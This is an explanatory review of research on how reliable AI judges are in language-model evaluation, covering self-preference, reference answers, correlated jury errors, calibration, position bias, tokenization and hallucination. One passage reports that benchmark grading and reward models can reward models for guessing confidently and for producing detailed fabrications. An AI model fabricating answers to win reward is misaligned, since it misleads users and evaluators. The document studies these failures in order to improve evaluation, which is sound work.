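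Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the bias also persists when rubrics are narrow. They chose tasks where a program can check every criterion, such as "use no commas" or "pass this software test". They then measured how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed, and divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge that wrongly passes 3% of its own failures and 2% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

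On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5, although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. On simple writing instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

GPT-5's ratio is hard to interpret because it does not control for difficulty. The bugs that remain in a strong programmer's code tend to be subtle, and GPT-5 might overlook equally subtle bugs in anyone's code. Roytburg and colleagues uncovered the same confusion between difficulty and favouritism. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for item difficulty and judge quality, but GPT-5's true favouritism may still be a good deal smaller than a factor of 20.

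Even a modest bias can matter on a leaderboard. On HealthBench, where many criteria are matters of opinion, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. Well-written criteria did not remove the bias, so the researchers suspect that removing it entirely will require training the judge further or steering it.

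### Questions the judge cannot answer

If models judge badly on questions they get wrong, the problem is much larger than self-preference. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then graded 1,200 answers from six models.

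The researchers measured agreement between judges and experts with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement one would expect by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for GPT-4o when it had to pick the correct answer out of two:

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
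| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer itself. When its own answer was wrong, using that answer as a reference made its judgments worse. With an expert's answer as the reference, it judged almost as well on questions it couldn't answer as on those it could. A small model given an expert's answer could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

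A judge can do worse with a faulty reference than with none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' answers so that they looked the same but reached a wrong result. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a faulty one. Such faults are common in practice. Of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for this part of MT-Bench, 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

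Judges don't always follow the reference answer they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for wrong ones and found that judges often graded by what they had learned in training instead. This can lead to a correct verdict when the reference is wrong, but it could also lead to a wrong verdict when the reference is right and the judge is mistaken.

Experts do not have to write every reference answer. When they checked GPT-4o's answers and kept the correct ones as references, agreement was 0.61, not far below the 0.69 achieved with expert-written references on the same questions. Someone still has to check the answers, and the method suits questions with a definite answer better than requests for a travel blog post. Current models can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not, so the difficulty now lies with harder questions, which fewer people can check.

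Knowing how a judge works inside would not obviously lift this limit. If the judge never learned an accounting rule, an engineer won't find the rule by searching its attention heads. If it did learn the rule but failed to apply it, an engineer might learn something from its activations that the verdict doesn't show.

### Juries and shared mistakes

A designer who does not trust a single judge can use several. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, has three judges from three developers grade each essay and uses the median score. If they give 6, 7 and 12 points, the essay gets 7, so the one generous judge has little influence. *GPBam* also submits three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. High marks for either of the last two would show, without any human grading, that a judge is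 unreliable.

Combining several judges often improves reliability. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on writing instructions, with no loss of accuracy.

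How much a jury helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of answers, independently of each other, the majority errs on only 2.8%. If they all err on the same answers, the majority still errs on 10%, so the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap. The simple version on which they built it is

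k = (observed overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (1 − overlap expected by chance),

where overlap is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected overlap of 82%. If the observed overlap is 91%, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' own measure also takes account of whether two models chose the same wrong answer and how much probability they gave it.

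The researchers then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Benchmark designers who only forbid a judge to grade its own answers therefore leave some of this bias in place.

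The same study found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and finds that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. Choosing jurors from different companies should help a little, but the best available models may still make many of the same mistakes.

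More recent results also suggest that different judges tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a cheaper and faster kind of rubric judge. The median of the three language models repeated 82 of 84 errors that Jev made with high confidence. On HealthBench, the individual language-model judges repeated Jev's errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected from independent judges.

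Some of these shared "errors" may be mistakes in the human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations are not always reliable. When four judges agree with each other but not with the label, it is worth having a person recheck the case. But their agreement doesn't prove the label wrong, because shared blind spots would produce it too.

### Calibrating a judge on human labels

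A designer can also accept that the judge makes errors, measure how often, and correct the total. Doctors do the same when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose experts label a sample of answers and find that a judge passes 90% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones. The designer then runs the judge on a large new set, and it passes 62%. If b is the true share of good answers, the judge passes 90% of b and wrongly passes 20% of the rest:

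0.62 = 0.90 × b + 0.20 × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%.

The designer gets the right total without knowing which verdicts were wrong, let alone why.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, an AI judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers, but it accepted only 62.1% of the answers while the humans accepted 72.0%. The judge was too strict. It rejected 97% of the bad answers but passed only 85% of the good ones. A designer could use those two rates to correct the judge's scores on further answers of the same kind. But according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluators either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes such as asking it several times.

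Calibration fails when the error rates change. Imagine that the designer of the first example tests a new model. It is also right 60% of the time, but its mistakes are more subtle, and the judge catches only half of them. The judge now passes

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 74%.

The designer, still using the old rates, calculates (0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 and reports 77%. The truth is still 60%.

The judge has not changed, and nothing about the 74% looks suspicious. The error would also put models in the wrong order. An older model that is right 65% of the time, and makes only the obvious kind of mistake, would pass just 65.5% of the time and rank below the worse model. Training makes this more likely, because a model that learns from a judge's scores is rewarded for the mistakes the judge misses.

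### How many human labels can a judge save?

The remedy is to collect fresh human labels for each new model. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a theorem on how many labels the designer needs.

A high agreement rate does not justify skipping the labels. Suppose a judge marks other models on 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, and 80 of its own answers are right. Model X is right on the same 80 questions and 10 more, so it differs from the judge on 10 and scores 90. Model Y is right on all 100, so it differs on 20 and scores 80. Y scores lower than X because the judge counts every improvement on its own answers as a mistake.

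This is an extreme case, since real models do not improve on each other so neatly. But in the worst case, a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could score one model 15 points too high and another 15 points too low. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart, and leading models often differ by only two or three points.

Dorner and colleagues therefore study methods that combine many verdicts with a few human labels. In the simplest one, the designer corrects the judge's pass rate on a large set by the average difference between the experts' and the judge's verdicts on a small random sample. In the example with the subtle mistakes, the judge passes 74% of 10,000 answers. Experts label 200 of them and accept 120, while the judge passed 148 of the same 200. The judge's pass rate on the sample was 14 points too high, so the corrected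 estimate for the full set is 60%.

This works whatever the judge's biases are, and it requires no theory of them. The weak point is that the correction itself rests on just 200 answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible weighting, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth for the model under test. For the judge that catches 80% of mistakes, ρ² works out at about 0.50, so 200 labels become as informative as 400 would be without a judge. When the judge catches only half of the mistakes, ρ² falls to about 0.20, and 200 labels are worth only 250.

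Their main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the judged model is right, then ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. A judge with 80% agreement meets these conditions when it evaluates a model with 85% accuracy, and collecting more verdicts from it would not raise the limit.

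The researchers checked the theorem against MT-Bench and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings stayed below half in every case but one, in which the leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Savings were often much smaller than the theorem allows. The results improved slightly when the judge reported probabilities instead.

The limit is less strict where judging is much easier than answering. If a judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the maximum rises from 2 to 20, so 200 labels could be worth up to 4,000. A judge given a verified reference answer, or a specialised judge trained on plenty of expert labels, may come close to that. The theorem also assumes that experts label a random sample, and choosing the answers more cleverly can reduce the number of labels needed somewhat further.

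The theorem applies to any substitute for a human label, whether it comes from a prompted judge, a poorly instructed crowdworker or a probe that reads activations, so access to internals does not avoid it. A probe would save more human labels than the judge only if its readings matched the truth more closely than the judge's verdicts do, and the designer would need human labels to find that out.

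## Which weaknesses of judges follow from how language models are built?

Nearly all AI judges are transformers, so a designer can know something about a judge's internals without seeing its weights. If some of the judge's weaknesses follow from the transformer architecture, the designer can predict them before running any tests.

A weakness can come from a model's training or deployment as well as its architecture. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s, had a purely architectural limit because they predicted each word from only the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both, although one should end with "her mind" and the other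 with "his mind". Over the two sentences it errs at least half the time, whatever its training data.

A transformer reads the whole sentence, so if it failed here, the cause would be its training, and better training could fix it. Other failures depend on how the judge is deployed. A judge that has to reply with a single letter may fail where the same model would succeed if it could reason first or run a program.

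### Why the order of two answers can matter

Researchers have traced position bias to the architecture more precisely than any other weakness. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines which operations in a transformer could give a different result when two answers change places.

Most of them cannot. An MLP produces the same output for the same vector wherever the token is. Only attention combines information from different tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a query (q), a key (k) and a value (v), which are three shorter vectors. Its output for token i is a weighted sum of values:

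output for token i = sum of aᵢⱼ × vⱼ over all tokens j up to i

The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The head gets them by computing a score for each pair of tokens,

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d,

where d is the length of the query, then raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Before it multiplies qᵢ and kⱼ, the model adjusts both according to where the two tokens are in the prompt. This adjustment is the position encoding.

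A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so token order can affect the result in only two ways. The position encoding changes the scores, and the restriction to tokens "up to i", called the causal mask, determines which tokens are included in the sum. Because of the mask, only the second answer's tokens can draw on the other answer.

Suppose a judge is about to write its verdict, and both answers have an attention score of 1 before position encoding. They would then get equal attention. If the position encoding lowers the more distant answer's score by 0.5, that answer gets 38% of the attention and the nearer one gets 62%. RoPE, the most popular encoding, tends to favour nearby text in this way. According to Wang and colleagues, the causal mask tends to favour distant text. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) adds a third influence, the "attention sink", in which models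 give disproportionate attention to the first few tokens of a prompt, whatever those tokens mean.

The mask also has a less direct effect. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Mistral-7B, find one entry in a list of 50. The model did worst when the entry was in the middle. The researchers then changed the mask in layers 2 to 8 only, so that the entry's tokens could not attend to anything before them, as if the entry came first. Attention to middle entries then rose in layers 15 to 20, where the mask was unchanged, almost to the level of entries at the beginning. Information about position must therefore have travelled in the vectors themselves, so adjusting the position encoding alone would probably not be enough to remove position bias. This was a retrieval task, however, and a judge comparing two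 answers may behave differently.

### Removing the bias by changing the computation

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, makes two changes to a judge's attention and requires no training.

The first change, to the attention mask, lets tokens in each answer attend to tokens in the other. Within an answer, a token still attends only to the tokens before it, because otherwise the judge would lose the order of the words.

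The second concerns the positions of the answers. For tokens inside an answer, PINE treats that answer as the last one in the prompt. For tokens that come after both answers, including the verdict, it calculates how relevant each answer is to the token, using queries and keys without position encoding. It then divides each answer's relevance by its length and places the answer with the higher result nearer to the token. In a pilot experiment without this division, the models showed a length bias instead of a position bias.

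The proof that answer order no longer matters goes layer by layer. At the start, each token's vector depends only on the token itself. If the vectors entering a layer do not depend on which answer came first, the relevance measurements do not either, since they leave out position encoding. The positions that PINE assigns and the set of tokens that each token can see are also unaffected by the order. Attention therefore gives the same output in both orders, and so does the MLP, because it works on one token at a time. The vectors entering the next layer are then the same in both orders, and the argument repeats for each layer up to the verdict. If PINE left even one attention head unchanged, order could affect the verdict through that head.

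The theorem guarantees that the verdict is the same in both orders, but not that it is correct. It also assumes that the text of each answer is fixed, so if the prompt labels the answers "A" and "B" and the judge prefers whichever is called A, PINE does not remove that preference.

### Is PINE better than swapping the answers?

Wang and colleagues tested PINE on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. They report a consistent gain of 8 to 10 percentage points on its reasoning set, which consists of programming and maths problems. These are the accuracies behind that claim:

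| Judge | Better answer first | Better answer second | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3 | 66.0 | 65.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8 | 80.3 | 78.9 | 87.6 |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B | 43.3 | 57.2 | 48.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen-1.5-4B | 42.8 | 62.3 | 54.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 62.1 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-32B | 78.3 | 73.6 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 83.0 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 69.0 |
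| Qwen-2.5-72B | 93.7 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 91.3 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 90.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 86.2 |

With PINE, Llama-3-70B overtook GPT-4-0125-preview (86.9) and GPT-4o (86.6), two of OpenAI's leading models at the time. But gains over the random order ranged from 0.8 to 11.7 points across the nine judges, and only four judges gained between 8 and 10.

The random-order baseline is also odd. It puts the better answer first about half the time, so its accuracy should be close to the average of the two fixed orders in the first two columns. For Llama-3-8B that average is 73.2, but the random order scored 65.3, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. Measured against the fixed-order average, PINE's mean gain across the nine judges falls from 7.1 points to about 3.5, and Qwen-1.5-72B loses almost 7 points.

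The table also shows that a judge's order bias depends only partly on its architecture. The two smallest Qwen models did better when the better answer came second, and the large ones did better when it came first, although they all belong to one family. The causal mask and the position encoding explain why order can affect a verdict, but which answer benefits, and by how much, depends on what the model learned. A designer can find this out most easily by swapping the answers.

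The main alternative to PINE is swapping, which averages the judge's results over both orders of the answers and requires no theory. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on two small judges. PINE was more accurate by 4.4 and 4.8 points on the reasoning set, but by less than one point on all of RewardBench. PINE's unoptimised code took about twice as long as normal judging, about the same as the two runs that swapping requires. With PINE, some judges answered the user's question instead of comparing the answers, or gave their verdict in the wrong format. PINE also requires access to the judge's weights, while swapping works on any judge.

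PINE has a clearer advantage when a judge compares many answers in a single prompt. Covering every order of k answers takes k! runs, which is 2 for two answers and 120 for five. But a designer rarely needs every order. Five answers make ten pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 20 runs. Scoring each answer separately takes five runs and avoids order effects altogether. For ordinary judging, then, the theory explains the bias well but improves only modestly on these simpler remedies.

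### Position bias in current models

Newer models show less position bias even without PINE. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave eight models about 14,000 multiple-choice questions four times, with the correct option always at A, then always at B, then C, then D. They measured the gap between each model's accuracy at its best and worst positions.

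When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Prompting them to think step by step reduced the gap to 5.1 for Qwen3 and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer.

These models still process text from left to right, so the architectural cause remains. But a model that writes out its reasoning does so after reading all the options, and it can weigh each one again as it writes. Letting the judge reason before its verdict is easier for a designer than changing its attention mechanism.

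The improvement is uneven, though. On Chinese versions of the questions, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning. Li and colleagues also tested question answering, not the comparison of two long answers, which may be harder. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), judges show the most position bias when the two answers are close in quality. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges for software engineering, found that biases usually have larger effects on hard cases. A current judge may therefore pass a swap test on easy pairs and fail it on the close pairs that decide leaderboard rankings. Some developers now train against this by rewarding a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as for being correct.

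### Letters the judge does not see

A language model receives tokens instead of letters, and a token often covers several letters. Kalai and colleagues give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D/EEP/SEE/K. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds the word contains, and it answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta's chatbot and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar mistakes, with answers as high as 7.

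Tokenisation makes spelling hard but not impossible, because a model can learn from its training data that the token "EEP" contains two Es and a P. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably answered letter-counting questions correctly by spelling the word out, which turns one token into several. However, in the reasoning that Kalai and colleagues print, R1 leaves out one of the word's four Es. This did not affect its count of Ds, but it would have made a count of Es wrong.

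Tokenization matters for a judge whenever a criterion depends on characters, such as whether a summary stays under 280 characters, whether the first letters of a poem's lines spell a name, or whether two long serial numbers are identical. Two serial numbers that differ in one digit may break into tokens at different places. Someone who knows about tokens can foresee this whole group of errors and write test cases for each, while someone who has only seen a judge miscount letters might treat the mistake as a curiosity.

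The remedy is to give the task to a one-line program, which can count characters or compare strings without error. The designer can put the result in the judge's prompt or let the program decide that criterion. Pombal and colleagues, for example, used programs to check for commas. Reasoning has largely overcome the limit for short words, but for a 2,000-character text a program is still cheaper and less likely to make a mistake.

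### How much computation fits into a verdict

A transformer also does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. If a judge with 80 layers must give its verdict immediately, the verdict can depend on a chain of at most 80 layers, whether the judge is reading a limerick or a 30-page proof. If the judge first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, each token becomes input for the ones after it, and the chain can grow to about 40,000 layers.

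Michael Hahn has proved that this restriction prevents a transformer from robustly recognising, in a single pass, some simple patterns in strings of any length, such as whether a string contains an even number of 1s. This holds even if the transformer computes with perfect precision. The proof does not cover a model that writes down a running tally.

But writing out the steps does not guarantee success. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. The researchers then trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when its training examples showed every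 step.

On a set of multiplications larger than those in training, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one mistake in the working. A judge that compared only final answers would have accepted all of these answers.

Dziri and colleagues think that the models mostly matched patterns from their training data instead of learning a general method. The partial calculations needed for a test problem had appeared in the training data more often when the model solved the problem than when it failed. This is only a correlation, but pattern matching would explain why accuracy collapsed on problems larger than those in training.

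A further cause, in their view, is that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability 1 − ε, and its errors are independent, it gets n steps right with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A 100-step calculation is correct about 37% of the time if each step is 99% accurate, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% accurate.

They also analyse chains in which each step uses the previous result. Let c be the highest chance that a step after a mistake returns to the right value. As the chain gets longer, the upper limit on the chance of success approaches

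c / (c + ε).

With ε at 1% and c at 0.1%, the limit is about 9%. Dziri and colleagues assume that c is much smaller than ε, because a model that has made a mistake could recover only by luck. That assumption is the argument's weak point. If a model rereads its work and has a 20% chance of recovering at each step, the same formula gives a limit of 95%. Reasoning models often do correct themselves, so the result does not show that they must fail on long problems.

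The researchers note that transformers can, in theory, represent all three tasks. The failures therefore came from training and from how the models worked through problems, not from the architecture itself. The 59% is also not a reliable description of current judges, because a judge that can run code does not have to do the multiplication itself.

Errors can still accumulate when a judge checks many steps. A judge that raises a false alarm on 1% of steps, independently, will reject a correct 100-step solution about 63% of the time. Having the judge check each step three times and go by the majority lowers this to about 3% if the three checks err independently, but doesn't help if they share the same misunderstanding. Running the calculation as a program, or giving the judge a verified result to compare, avoids the problem for the steps it covers.

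Some limits apply to every judge, including human ones. Kalai and colleagues give the example of secure encryption. No efficient method can tell better than by chance whether a message is the correct decryption of a coded text without the key, so better reasoning would not help a judge. A program that has the key can check this instantly. Similarly, a reference answer can turn a problem nobody can solve quickly into a simple comparison.

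### What training rewards

The most general account of why models state falsehoods comes from Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and trace it to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Their argument does not assume a transformer or any other particular architecture, or that the model predicts one word at a time.

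The proof turns a language model into a kind of judge. Take a collection of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods. Accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and reject it otherwise. Leaving aside some correction terms, the researchers show that

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of errors in these verdicts.

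If the verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, the model will write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. A model that cannot recognise errors must therefore also make them, but one that makes many errors may still be good at recognising them. So the theorem does not explain Krumdick and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o judged badly on the questions it had answered wrongly, and it does not rule out judges that do better.

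Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For these, the theorem gives a minimum error rate based on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should be wrong on at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. With 100 million training examples of this kind, the correction terms lower that minimum only to about 18%. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared at all, and the model will have to guess those.

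This minimum applies only to a model fresh from pretraining whose probabilities match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a database and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered only the questions those tools cover and said "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that later training fails to teach models to admit ignorance more often because the grading discourages it.

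Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it says "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it gets about 6 more right and scores about 76, but also gives about 24 false answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

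The tenth benchmark, WildBench, uses AI judges. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. A judge that follows these instructions could therefore give an invented answer more points than an honest admission of ignorance. When the judge is a reward model, its errors also affect the model it judges. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that if the reward favours long and confident answers over accurate ones, training pushes the model towards detailed fabrications.

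Designers can fix this part of the problem without any access to internals. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and for a confidence threshold t a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t) points.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which does not fit its formula). The model that guessed on 30 questions would score 76 − 24 × 3 = 4, and the one that answered "I don't know" would still score 70.

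The same scoring can apply to the judge, which is also a language model and may also have learned to guess. A designer can let it reply "cannot tell", choose among judges by a score that penalises wrong verdicts more than missing ones, and send the undecided cases to people. The probabilities behind a verdict could also help identify uncertain cases, but later training can make them less reliable. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but afterwards they matched it less well. A designer should therefore check a judge's probabilities against human labels before using them to measure its confidence.

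## Do evaluators judge better when they know how models fail?

A designer who knows about tokens can write better tests for a judge, but it is less obvious that this knowledge helps an evaluator while it is judging. Researchers studied this question with people before they studied it with AI judges.

### Learning when an AI errs

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) distinguished knowing how an AI works from knowing when it errs. They studied the second, a person's mental model of the AI's "error boundary", which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong.

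The researchers hired people online to play a game about an assembly line. For each object, an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. Accepting the recommendation earned the worker 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. The worker could also press a "compute" button, which gave the correct label but paid nothing. At these stakes, accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so expertise didn't help. Workers could earn a high score only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

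When Marvin's errors followed a simple, exact rule, people learned it. One worker, whose Marvin failed on every small circle, first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally when each object had more features.

They had much more trouble with inconsistent errors. In one version, Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50%. The payoffs may explain part of this. On objects outside the rule, accepting Marvin's advice earned an average of only

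0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent,

compared with 4 cents when Marvin never erred there, so workers gained less from learning the rule. The groups were also small, with 25 workers each, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players. This probably removed some slow learners too.

### Seeing how an AI works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of knowing how a model works inside, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw the model's formula along with its predictions, while others saw only the same predictions. The shorter of two formulas used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

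People who saw the short formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see a formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

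The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This warning helped people more than an explanation of the model did. Participants who saw it moved further from the model's inflated price, and among them, those who saw the formula now did about as well as those who did not.

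Seeing the pricing formula hindered the participants, but they were laypeople who used it for a few minutes, so the result may not carry over to engineers who study a language model for months. The researchers, who were experts, used the same formula to design the test. They saw from it that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment. They note that this kind of analysis would have been harder with a model whose internals they could not see.

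### What people infer from a chatbot's answers

People who use chatbots usually have no formula or list of known errors, so they have to generalise from the answers they see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these generalisations across 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

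The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict these revisions, and compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight larger models. People often generalised wrongly. For example, seeing Llama-2-70B solve a puzzle about football players swapping positions made people more confident that it would solve another puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got the second one wrong.

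Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes do a lot of harm, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because people trust them too much. But the difference between models is tiny in the strictest setting, where a person uses a model only when at least 99% sure of its answer. The score in that setting depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model's wrong answers. GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the highest, 0.392. These scores mean that people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, and Alpaca's about 61%, so they trusted both models' wrong answers far too much.

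In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

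The researchers also had the models write explanations that opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's probability, participants' AUROC was higher and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. But participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate. Most of them lacked the expertise to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A developer could use the probabilities to add these phrases without examining any activations.

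These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but later work has found similar results. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) reviews studies of realistic factual questions and finds that models' confidence signals mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. People also remain hard to train. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), users who were taught the patterns in a model's failures became better at anticipating errors in 10 subjects and worse in 4.

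### Giving AI judges a list of errors

Listing known errors in an AI judge's prompt takes much less effort than teaching them to a person. Such lists often help the judge find more errors, but they can also make it report errors that aren't there. Warning a judge about its own self-preference is a different measure, because it concerns the judge's failures rather than the judged model's.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows both effects. The researchers planted contradictions, hallucinations and omissions of a necessary premise in written chains of reasoning. With a generic prompt, the judge detected 31% of the omissions. With definitions of the three error types, it detected 79% without raising more false alarms. When the prompt also told the judge to check for missing premises, it detected 90%. But false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and the judge became worse at detecting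 the other two types of error.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 chains omit a premise and the other 900 are sound. The prompt with definitions would find 79 omissions and raise 180 false alarms, while the more targeted prompt would find 90 and raise 450. Someone who checked every flagged chain would have to read 270 more sound ones to find 11 more omissions. If the monitor were looking for rare misconduct, each additional detection would bring even more false alarms.

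A list of errors sometimes helps less. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural errors in text, gave judges definitions and examples of seven error types. The share of errors they found rose by 4.5 percentage points for simpler types and 6.8 points for more nuanced ones. Examples alone were not enough, and the error types they covered affected which errors the judges could find.

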